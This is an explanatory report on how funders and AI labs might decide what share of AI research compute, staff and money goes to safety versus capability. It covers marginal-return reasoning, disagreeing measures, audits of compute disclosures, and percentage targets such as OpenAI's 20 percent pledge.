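# How funders might decide what share of AI research effort goes to safety

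## What funders are deciding and how a share can be judged

Capability research is work to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply, and safety research is work to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Both require salaries and computing power ("compute"), and anyone who pays for AI research divides these between the two, on purpose or by default. The safety share is safety research as a percentage of the two combined.

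Funders in agriculture and global health have faced a similar choice for decades, and economists and health researchers have built formal methods to help them make it. How far those methods apply to AI depends on who is choosing, what they can reallocate, and what would count as a good division.

### Who decides, and what they control

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, make the largest decisions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three uses for a lab's compute: serving customers, developing stronger models, and making those models safer. All three compete for the same chips. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in a company filing that Gan quotes, so its managers can in principle move chips from one use to another without outside approval. They also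 control hiring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder. A lab can change the share that goes to safety by changing how it spends on any of the first three.

According to *Science under Scarcity* (Alston, Norton and Pardey, 1995), governments fund public agricultural research in two steps. Politicians set the total budget, and research administrators then divide it among problems, programmes, people and places. With AI, governments can also regulate research that they do not pay for. In Gan's model, such a regulator chooses how a private lab divides its compute.

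Philanthropic funders mostly have money to grant and no large stock of chips. A foundation can spend its whole AI budget on safety and leave capabilities research to the companies, so the split between the two may be easy to decide. Its harder choice is whether the next million dollars would do more good in AI safety or in, say, malaria prevention.

### What counts as safety research

Safety research includes the work of two teams described on Anthropic's *Research* page. The alignment team studies the risks of AI models and looks for ways to keep future models honest and harmless. The interpretability team studies what happens inside a language model when it produces an answer. Capability research includes training more capable models and running experiments to improve algorithms and data, according to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

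Some work improves both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. The technique makes models less likely to give harmful answers. It also makes them much better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

How to count work that advances both safety and capability depends on the purpose of the count. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into capability, and they count as capability any work that advances it at all, even if that work also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly prefer restricting some harmless work to exempting work that speeds up AI, and they concede that the boundary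 is too fuzzy for a precise measure. This bias is sensible for limiting AI progress but poor for measuring safety effort, because it leaves out work that improves safety as well as capability. If a lab spends 90 units on pure capability work, 4 on pure safety work and 6 on work that is both, its safety share is 4 percent under the strict rule and 10 percent if the mixed work counts as safety.

The choice of denominator matters about as much. Gan's reference lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety gets 5 percent of the lab's total compute but 9 percent of its research compute, and only the second figure is safety's share of research. Public targets use different denominators. As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to put 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far into one kind of safety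 research over four years, while Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Telling which target is larger requires knowing how much of a lab's compute goes to research.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This report calls 6 percent safety and 94 percent other research the starting split.

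### Ranking, setting a total, setting a split

The term "priority-setting" is used for three different decisions. Ranking means putting options in order of merit. Setting a total means deciding how much to spend on research overall rather than on other things. Setting a split means deciding how much of a given total each area receives.

Most formal methods only rank programmes. Economists have often used the internal rate of return, for example, to judge past research. It is the interest rate at which a programme's benefits, discounted for the years they take to arrive, equal its costs. A programme that returns 40 percent ranks above one that returns 25 percent. But as Alston and colleagues point out, the rate doesn't show how large the investment is or how much the programme is worth, so a funder can't use it to decide whether the better programme should get 55 percent of the budget or 95.

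A ranking produces a split if every option has a fixed price. The funder starts at the top of the list and pays for each project until the money runs out. This is reasonable for a list of irrigation trials. But safety research as a whole has no fixed price. It can absorb one more researcher or a thousand more, so a funder could rank safety above capability research and still give it almost any share of the budget.

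The total amount of research and how it is split are also easily confused. Suppose Gan's reference lab doubles its safety compute from 5 to 10 percent of the lab's total compute. If the extra comes out of capability research, total research stays the same and the safety share of research rises to 18 percent. If it comes from compute used to serve customers, capability research is unchanged, total research grows, and the safety share rises to about 17 percent. The two shares are nearly the same, but the policies are very different because only the first slows the arrival of more capable models.

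### The return on the last dollar

To divide a budget among lines of research, a funder needs to know how the yield of each changes with spending, as well as how they rank. Economists call the relation between spending on a line of research and its yield a research production function. They usually assume that each increase in spending adds less than the one before, because the first researchers in a field take the most promising problems and later ones get what is left. Alston and colleagues note that without these diminishing returns, it might well be better to fund far fewer programmes.

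The marginal return is the extra benefit from the next unit of spending. The average return is the total benefit so far divided by the total spent. The table gives both for research on two crops, using invented figures. Each unit of spending is 10 million dollars, and the gains are in millions of dollars.

| Unit of spending | Wheat: gain from this unit | Wheat: average gain so far | Cassava: gain from this unit | Cassava: average gain so far |
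|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| 2nd | 50 | 70 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 3rd | 25 | 55 | 30 | 35 |
| 4th | 10 | 43.8 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 5th | 5 | 36 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose wheat and cassava each have three units of funding and a seventh becomes available. It should go to cassava, because a fourth unit would add 25 there and only 10 for wheat. This is true even though wheat's average gain so far is higher, at 55 against 35.

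After that the last unit on each crop yields 25, and no transfer helps. Moving a unit from wheat to cassava gives up 25 to gain 20, and moving one the other way gives up 25 to gain 10. This is the general rule for a split: a funder has divided a budget well when the last unit spent on each side yields the same benefit. If the yields differ, the funder can do better by moving money towards the side where the last unit yields more. The averages can stay far apart the whole time, as they do here. (The table also bears on the total. A unit costs 10, so a funder with no budget limit would stop at the fourth unit of wheat, which only just pays for itself, and carry on with cassava past the fifth.)

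Alston and colleagues recommend using average returns to decide whether to keep or close a programme, and marginal returns to decide how to divide an increase or a cut. Nobody is proposing to close either side of AI research, so the marginal return matters here, though much advocacy overlooks it. Evidence that past safety research was worth many times its cost is about average returns, as is evidence of the enormous commercial value of past capability research.

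A little algebra shows what the rule asks a funder to know. Gan assumes that capability advances in proportion to research compute raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was, and doubling the pace takes four times the compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the benefits of both kinds of research follow a curve of this shape, so that spending $x$ yields $a x^{p}$, where $a$ measures how productive the field is and $p$ is the power. The last unit then yields $a p x^{p-1}$. Setting this equal for safety ($s$) and capability ($c$) gives

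$$\frac{x_s}{x_c} = \left(\frac{a_s}{a_c}\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, two equally productive fields should get equal funding. If safety research is half as productive as capability research, it should get 20 percent. The starting split of 6 to 94 is correct only if safety research is about a quarter as productive. These shares are very sensitive to $p$. If $p$ is 0.8, so that returns diminish more slowly, a safety field half as productive as capability should get only 3 percent. A funder therefore needs to know both how productive each field is and how quickly its returns diminish, and the second is harder to find out.

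AI presents further difficulties. The two benefits have to be measured in the same unit, and it is not obvious how to weigh better software against a lower chance of disaster. Capability and safety research also affect each other, unlike research on the crops in the table, where work on cassava does not make work on wheat more urgent. In Gan's model, every gain in capability brings some danger, and safety knowledge reduces all later danger. The rule still applies, but the return on a unit of capability research must then include the harm it risks, which could make the return negative, and the return on a unit of safety research depends on how capable the systems will be.

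Alston and colleagues warn that changing a research programme costs money, and that faster changes cost more, because people need training and new facilities take time to work properly. So a share that is right for 2030 could be wasteful as a target for next year.

### Where the formal methods came from

In the late 1940s economists at the US Department of Agriculture and the University of Chicago found that extra land, labour and machinery explained only part of the growth in American farm output. They traced much of the rest to research and began to measure its returns. Vernon Ruttan recalls in his foreword to *Science under Scarcity* that by the early 1970s economists were turning those measurements into planning tools, with conferences on the subject in 1969 and 1975. By the mid-1980s public agricultural research cost 9.2 billion dollars a year worldwide, in 1980 prices. Projects typically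 took one to ten years to produce results, and farmers needed more time to adopt them. Alston and colleagues compare the odds of success to those of looking for oil or mining for diamonds. Most of the people who benefited had not paid for the research. A single farm captures little of the value of a better seed, so private firms do too little of the research (economists call this a market failure), and administrators had no market price to help them judge which work was worth having.

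Global health took up the problem later than farming, but under much the same pressures. Governments and donors supplied the money, trials took years and often failed, and the patients who stood to gain most could not pay enough to interest a drug company. In 1990 an international panel, the Commission on Health Research for Development, drew attention to how little of the world's health research money went to the illnesses of poor countries, where most early deaths occurred. Several manuals followed. The World Health Organization's reading list, *Methods with a focus on health R&D*, includes a guide to national priority-setting from 2000, guidelines from 2008 for the scoring procedure of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), and instructions from 2020 for the organization's own staff.

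Alston and colleagues report that some people in these fields objected to the methods, arguing that planning stifles new ideas and that loosely planned research had earned high returns anyway. They partly accept this, advising against formal analysis of individual projects but defending it for strategic choices between broad programmes. Dividing AI research between safety and capability is a very broad choice of this kind.

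The simplest methods are budget rules. A funder can repeat last year's split, fix a percentage, or use congruence, which gives each research area the same share of funding as its share of the value of output. Burden matching allocates money in proportion to harm, which health funders measure in years of healthy life lost. In expert scoring, such as the CHNRI method, many specialists score research options against set criteria, and their scores determine the ranking. Economic surplus analysis estimates the combined gain to consumers and producers when research makes a product cheaper.

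With cost-benefit analysis, a funder can put a money value on a lower chance of an AI catastrophe and compare it with the cost of the research. Newer economic models, including Gan's, describe how safety research and other AI research affect progress and danger, and are solved directly for the best allocation. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better a later decision, such as whether to release a powerful system, is likely to turn out if the funder pays for research first.

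## How much AI research effort goes to safety now

A funder using any of these methods needs to know how much safety research gets now, at least to compare it with the recommended share. Researchers and companies have published figures for people, papers, compute and money. Only those for papers and compute are percentages, and the two differ.

### People

AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers (FTEs) in September 2025, according to one researcher's count. About 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work such as policy research, governance and advocacy. The same researcher had counted 400 FTEs in 2022, 300 of them technical. A curve fitted to the technical headcount since 2010 rises by 21 percent a year. If growth continued at that rate, there were about 750 technical safety researchers by September 2026.

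The researcher searched for organisations with Google and an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety at each. The technical list has 70 organisations and the non-technical list has 45. The lists cover only organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many Chinese groups and university researchers who do the same work under another name. Some of the staff figures may also be wrong. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there put the true figure at about 18. Other errors inflate the total. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them work on risks from advanced AI. Apart Research is in the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

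The entries for frontier labs look low: 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they make up about a seventh of the technical total.

Calculating safety's share also requires a count of capability researchers made by the same rules, which the 2025 count doesn't include. If 600 technical safety researchers were 6 percent of the total, there would be about 9,400 capability researchers. Whether that is plausible depends on who counts as a capability researcher. Counting everyone who publishes on machine learning would give a far higher number, since two conferences alone accepted nearly 11,000 papers on subjects other than safety in 2026, and most papers have several authors. But then the safety count would also have to include everyone who publishes on safety.

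### Papers

Counting papers avoids this difficulty, because the safety papers and the total both come from a conference's list of accepted papers. Researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort 55,794 papers published since 2019 at the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

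| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing conference probably matters little, since the three conferences have had similar safety shares. The denominator matters more because it includes papers on fairness and explainability, which the classifier doesn't count as safety research but which aren't capability research either. If those papers made up a tenth of the 2026 total, removing them would raise the safety share from 8.3 to 9.3 percent.

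The growth is concentrated in a few subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers at conferences since 2019, 657 are on interpretability and 457 are on alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Only 9 are on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

The papers can also be used to check the headcount. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the researchers could retrieve, 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search will have missed some links, and many of the people who wrote the other papers presumably work on safety only part of the time. Even so, a count of staff at safety organisations must leave out a large share of the people who write safety papers.

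Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort for two reasons. A paper that took a student three months counts the same as one that took a company a thousand chips, and companies don't publish all their research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the pace of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 with access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab has less to lose by publishing a safety result, because the result gives competitors little advantage. If labs do publish safety work more readily, safety's share of papers overstates its share of the work, at least inside companies.

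### Computing power

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released on 17 September 2026, estimates that safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute. It also covers how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could check it, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

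Anthropic examined its compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It counted as safety research only work that did not also advance capability, and it left out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Both choices lower the measured share of compute going to safety. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share of compute does not necessarily mean a low share of attention.

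Anthropic found that safety received about 6 percent of the compute used for all its research, but about 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI carried out. The share is probably lower for all research because that total includes large training runs, which are almost entirely capability work. The 12 percent figure may be closer to the share of Anthropic's AI labour that goes to safety.

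A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety used 6 of 100 units of research compute in a week when one big training run used 30. If the run ended and those 30 units went to serving customers, research would use 70 units in total, and safety's share would rise from 6 to 8.6 percent with no additional safety experiments.

Anthropic's 6 percent could be far from the figure for AI research as a whole, because Anthropic is only one company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts its compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of a million or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Perhaps 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of that, and the rest went to uses such as recommendation systems and smaller developers' models.

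### Money

Most funders divide money, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to show how much goes to safety. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers and leave out salaries.

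A rough estimate of spending on safety compute is still possible if we assume what share of total compute goes to research. If research of both kinds took 55 percent of Anthropic's compute, and 6 percent of that research compute went to safety, its safety compute cost about 1.3 billion dollars a year at the rate of autumn 2026. If research took only 30 percent, it would be about 700 million. The 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount would cost 440 million dollars a year at an assumed 400,000 dollars each. So one lab's safety compute may well cost more than the field's entire staff as counted a year earlier, including those at universities, charities and government offices.

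Staff numbers and paper acknowledgements give some idea of which governments and foundations fund safety research, though not how much they spend. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about 135 of the 1,100 people between them. Among foundations, Open Philanthropy appears in the funding acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, far more than the next foundation, the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10. Foundation grants can pay for people much more easily than for frontier-scale compute. Anthropic's compute bill runs at 40 billion dollars a year.

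### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | What it covers | Safety share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2025 | About 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs at listed organisations | Unknown | No matching count of capability researchers |
| Papers, 2026 | 999 of 11,979 papers at two conferences | 8.3% | Leaves out unpublished company research |
| Compute, July 2026 | All of Anthropic's AI research in one week | About 6% | Leaves out work that serves both aims |
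| Compute for AI-run research, July 2026 | The part of Anthropic's research that AI carried out | About 12% | Covers only some of the research |
| Money, 2026 | Anthropic's compute bill of nearly 40 billion dollars a year | Unknown | Combines research with serving customers |

Some of the disagreement comes from covering different organisations, but the measures would differ even for a single lab with perfect records. Take an invented lab with 1,000 researchers, 150 of them on safety. Each capability researcher uses three times as much compute as each safety researcher. Compute accounts for 80 percent of the research budget and staff for 20 percent. Every researcher finishes one project a year, and the lab publishes half of its safety projects but only a tenth of its capability projects. The safety share is then:

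- 15 percent of people
- 5.6 percent of compute
- 7.4 percent of money
- 47 percent of papers

All of these are correct. A manager allocating chips needs the compute share, and a foundation that pays salaries will learn more from the share of people. Problems arise when someone sets a target in one unit and checks it in another. This lab could truthfully report that nearly half its papers are on safety, even though it spends about a fourteenth of its research budget on safety.

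### Work that is hard to classify

Every measure also depends on what someone decides to count as safety research. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of how a lab might report its compute: 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for research with little effect on capability, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, 19 percent for serving customers, 7 percent idle, and 2 percent for customer use that later feeds back into training. If all the research with little effect on capability counts as safety research, safety's share of research compute is 4 out of 68, or 5.9 percent. Counting the classifiers as well raises the share to 11 percent. If a tenth of the capability research also makes models safer and is counted as safety research too, the share rises to 20 percent, although the lab is using its compute exactly as before.

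Safety's share of papers also depends on what counts as safety research. Alignment training makes up about a fifth of the safety papers since 2019, and much of it also produces models that customers prefer. If the proportion was the same in 2026, not counting alignment training papers as safety papers would lower the share from 8.3 to 6.7 percent.

Westover and Sheffield propose a standard definition of "capabilities activities". They want a definition under which cutting the compute for these activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabeled their work to avoid the limit. Experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Counting everything an AI company does as capability would meet these conditions, but they want a narrower definition so that companies could use the rest of their compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to models,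 which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

Treating activities that use little compute as negligible works for slowing AI, since a few researchers with a handful of chips won't train a frontier model. But it is a poor rule for measuring safety effort. A theorist who spends a year studying whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves uses hardly any compute, so their work would barely count in compute-based figures, however valuable it was.

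The classification also becomes less reliable once money or permission depends on it. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research. A company that had to meet such a minimum would have good reason to count mixed work as safety. Anthropic was under no such requirement in July 2026, and it didn't count mixed work as safety, which lowered its reported safety share. This is some reason to think the 6 percent figure isn't inflated, though it doesn't show that the figure is accurate.

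### Checking what labs report

So far the public has to rely on Anthropic's own report of the number. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should verify the reports. The auditors would check that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims, and look for compute the company has not shown them. Without that search, a company could report honestly on one data centre while training its next model in an undisclosed one.

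Dean and Larsen describe how the reporting could work. A company logs every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip and who started the job. For research jobs, it also keeps the code, the data and a record of any further jobs that an AI agent launched. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, then uses AI and human judgement to sort the jobs into capability and other work. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capability category, weighted towards projects that use more compute. An auditor then verifies the disclosure.

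A sample of 30 would be more likely to reveal large abuses than small ones. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category belonged to capability projects, the chance of finding at least one of them in the sample would be $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96 percent. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45 percent. Both figures assume that a reader could recognise a capability project from a description written by the company.

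Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure would withstand a company determined to cheat, for instance by running research on another firm's chips. With further measures, they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even against such a company. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audit would be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research, which takes 64 percent in their example. But it couldn't reliably measure safety research, which takes at most 4 percent there, less than the possible error.

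Disclosing information to an auditor also doesn't make it public. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor figures like the compute split. METR, which also had extensive access in autumn 2026, could publish its main conclusions and state whether they relied on redacted material, but most of its best evidence stayed private. This may not matter much for a single percentage, because a company can release the figure without describing the projects behind it. It is harder for outsiders to check how a company defines safety research, because they would need to see the borderline projects.

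### Why counting people will mean less

The headcount was always an incomplete measure, and it is becoming less meaningful as AI systems take over research tasks. By August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, IT之家 reports. Leading a task here means roughly doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Anthropic used Claude both to study how the tasks were done and, in a separate instance, to grade them. The increase is consistent with a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, in which the median respondent thought that one of the company's models had multiplied output by four, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic believes the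 true gain is somewhat smaller.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how labour and compute combine. Software progress $P$ depends on research labour $L$, whether human or AI, and on research compute $C$:

$$P \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and the tests run on chips, so researchers and chips are worth little without each other. The formula describes progress in AI software, and safety research may depend less on compute. Still, it shows how a headcount can mislead. Suppose a lab has 100 people on safety and 100 on capability, and divides its research compute 6 to 94. Safety has half the people, but by this formula it produces only about 22 percent of the combined output. If AI then multiplies the capability team's labour by four and doesn't help the safety team, safety's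 share falls to about 12 percent with no change in headcount.

AI assistance makes headcount a misleading measure of safety's share of research only if it speeds up safety research more or less than other AI research. That difference can't be seen from a headcount. If AI helps both equally, their relative output stays the same, and a headcount misstates only the total amount of research.

Estimates differ on how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that this compute explains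 much of the gain. The dispute hardly matters for measuring effort, because a headcount leaves out both AI labour and extra compute, while a compute figure includes both, since AI labour runs on chips too.

### The starting split

For this reason the starting split of 6 to 94 is a split of compute. Compute is also the only one of these measures that shows how a frontier lab divides its research, and managers there can move compute between safety and other work. The 8.3 percent figure for papers covers far more organisations, but a funder can't reallocate papers.

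The figure is one company's own estimate for one week, and other labs may be well above or below it. The 94 percent includes work that makes models safer as well as more capable, so it is not pure capability research. The figure doesn't cover governance work or researchers outside the company. It may also become outdated quickly, because Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the leading labs agree to slow down.

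A method that starts from last year's budget carries forward any error in the estimate of the current safety share, while one that derives the best share from costs and benefits needs the current share only to calculate the size of the change. The estimate also affects what a funder can infer from current behaviour. Under the earlier formula for diminishing returns, with a power of one half, a 6 percent share is justified only if safety research is about a quarter as productive as capability research. If the true share is 12 percent, as in Anthropic's AI-run research, safety research would have to be more than a third as productive.

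## Simple budget rules: last year's split, fixed percentages and value of output

Research administrators often divide their budgets by rule of thumb, because a rule needs little data and takes almost no effort to apply. AI companies and their critics have mostly chosen fixed percentages.

### Last year's split

Agricultural economists use the term "precedence" for a rule in which a funder starts with last year's budget and raises or lowers each area's funding, usually by a little. When the total budget grows, every area's funding normally grows in the same proportion. The shares tend to change greatly only when something disrupts the whole system, and by then the funder is no longer following the rule.

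Precedence would keep safety's share of AI research at its starting 6 percent, however fast the total grows. If a lab quadrupled its research compute, its safety teams would get four times as many chips but the same share. If managers let the share rise by one percentage point a year, which would be generous under this rule, it would reach 20 percent in 2040.

The case for precedence is that a field funded for years already has skilled people, working equipment and half-finished projects, so another dollar may do more there than in a field that must recruit its first team. Steady funding also suits work that takes years to produce results. In AI, these arguments mostly favour capability research, which has had far more money, although precedence would also protect existing safety teams from a sudden cut.

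The main objection to this rule is that it favors existing research without considering future benefits. Research that has run out of good problems can keep its money, and a new field has no base to grow from. For example, a funder who divided safety money by past conference papers would give control research 0.4 percent of it.

An extra dollar does more good in the larger field if accumulated skill matters most, but in the smaller one if diminishing returns matter most. Economists who study agricultural research admit that they don't understand how knowledge is produced well enough to say which effect is usually stronger. A funder therefore can't defend the 6 percent by pointing to capability research's stronger record, or condemn it just because safety research is small.

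Repeating last year's split makes most sense when someone originally chose it for a good reason. Anthropic's 6 percent measures how its researchers used chips in one week, and it probably resulted from many decisions about individual projects. Repeating it would turn the combined result of those decisions into a policy.

### Percentage targets in agriculture and health

In 1981 the World Bank suggested that countries spend about 2 percent of the value of their agricultural output on agricultural research. Governments of rich countries were then spending roughly 1.5 percent, and by 2000 they had passed 2 percent. Poorer countries as a group stayed near half a percent over the same period. The African Union later set a minimum of 1 percent, but sub-Saharan Africa as a whole spent about 0.4 percent in 2016.

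Health research has a similar history. The Commission on Health Research for Development recommended in 1990 that developing countries put at least 2 percent of national health spending into research and the training of researchers, and that aid agencies set aside 5 percent of their health aid for the same purpose. Few countries or donors met these targets. Ministers who met in Bamako in 2008 repeated both percentages, but they applied the 2 percent to health ministry budgets, which are smaller than total national health spending, so the target was easier to meet.

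The usual criticism is that one percentage cannot suit every country. A programme to breed a better bean costs about the same whether farmers will plant it on a thousand hectares or a million, so a small country needs a higher research intensity to run the same programme. But a small country with a large neighbour and a similar climate can borrow the neighbour's seeds and spend less. Economists at the International Food Policy Research Institute responded in 2016 with an index that accounts for a country's size, income, mix of crops and opportunities to borrow research. By that standard, some countries spending less than 1 percent were doing reasonably well.

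AI labs differ in the same ways. A company that trains small models some way behind the frontier can use safety techniques that others have published, but a company building the most capable model in the world may face problems that nobody has studied and have no other company's work to draw on.

The targets in agriculture and health also measure total research spending relative to the size of the sector it serves, while most AI targets measure safety relative to other research or to all of a lab's compute. An agricultural-style target for AI would be a percentage of revenue. At 2 percent, a lab with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year would have to spend 1 billion on safety research. That falls within the earlier estimate of 700 million to 1.3 billion dollars for Anthropic's yearly safety compute, so a target of this size might require little change.

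### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the pledge mentioned earlier, 20 percent of its secured compute over four years, together with a team called Superalignment. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI argued that such systems could threaten humanity's survival and that nobody knew how to control them. This is a good reason to spend a lot, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 20 percent rather than 10 or 40.

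Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI denies breaking the promise. In 2024 it wrote that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company, and that it was still honouring it. That interpretation of the commitment is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the team and the compute together. It is also hard to check whether OpenAI was honouring the commitment, since the company didn't publish how much compute its other safety work used.

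The wording did not specify a schedule, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The percentage also applied only to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the company's total was growing quickly.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and the total tripled every year, which is about how fast its compute spending rose between 2025 and 2026. Over four years it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in all. On the generous reading, safety gets 20 units every year, for a total of 80 units, or 2 percent of all the compute. On the 5 percent reading, safety gets half a percent of all the compute. So OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given safety a smaller share of its compute than the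 5 percent that Gan's reference lab gives.

The public percentage did little for the Superalignment team, whose compute still depended on OpenAI's ordinary budgeting. The company reassessed compute allocations every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests. They also said that the team lost the only member with enough influence to win compute for it when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who led the team, stopped working at the company. One source, however, said that the shortage had existed from the start.

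The episode also offers some evidence about marginal returns. One source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas, which suggests that more chips would have been useful. But researchers who are short of equipment tend to think more would be useful, whatever their field, and nobody ran the experiments that would have shown whether it was true here.

Twenty percent came up again at OpenAI in August 2026, this time as the approximate compute overhead of monitoring models while they work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring is a running expense and doesn't produce new safety knowledge, so it falls outside the safety share as this report defines it, although a company that wanted to look generous might include it.

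### A third of the budget

Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, on the grounds that this would make safety funding comparable to capability funding. If safety received exactly a third, it would get half as much as the rest of the budget, so safety and capability funding would be equal only if another third went to something other than these two kinds of research.

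Under the earlier formula for diminishing returns, with a power of one half, a funder would have to believe that safety research is about 71 percent as productive as capability research to justify a safety share of a third. A share of 25 percent requires about 58 percent. Bengio and colleagues did not estimate this relative productivity. They listed unsolved technical problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, and argued that the field was far too small for them. Their argument for a share above 6 percent is persuasive, but it doesn't favor a third over a quarter or a half.

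Safety researchers also might not be able to use the money quickly if their share jumped. If a lab quadrupled its research compute in a year and raised the safety share from 6 percent to a third, its safety teams would have 22 times as much compute as before. AI agents might run many of the extra experiments, but people would still have to decide which ones were worth running.

### The proposals of 2026

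Several proposals from 2026 use percentages to slow AI development as well as to fund safety. One of them, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August, suggests that the US government set minimum shares for how companies use their compute, for example 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for "transparent" safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety portion. Auditors would then not need to judge whether each project is really safety work, because a company that did capability research there would be giving its results to competitors.

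Together the two minimums leave 5 percent of compute for everything else. Gan's reference lab would have to cut its capability research from 50 percent of its compute to at most 5 percent. If progress rises with the square root of research compute, capability would advance at about a third of its former pace. Safety would make up at least 83 percent of research. Reserving 25 percent of all compute for safety is therefore a much larger change than Bengio's third of research, even though the percentage is lower.

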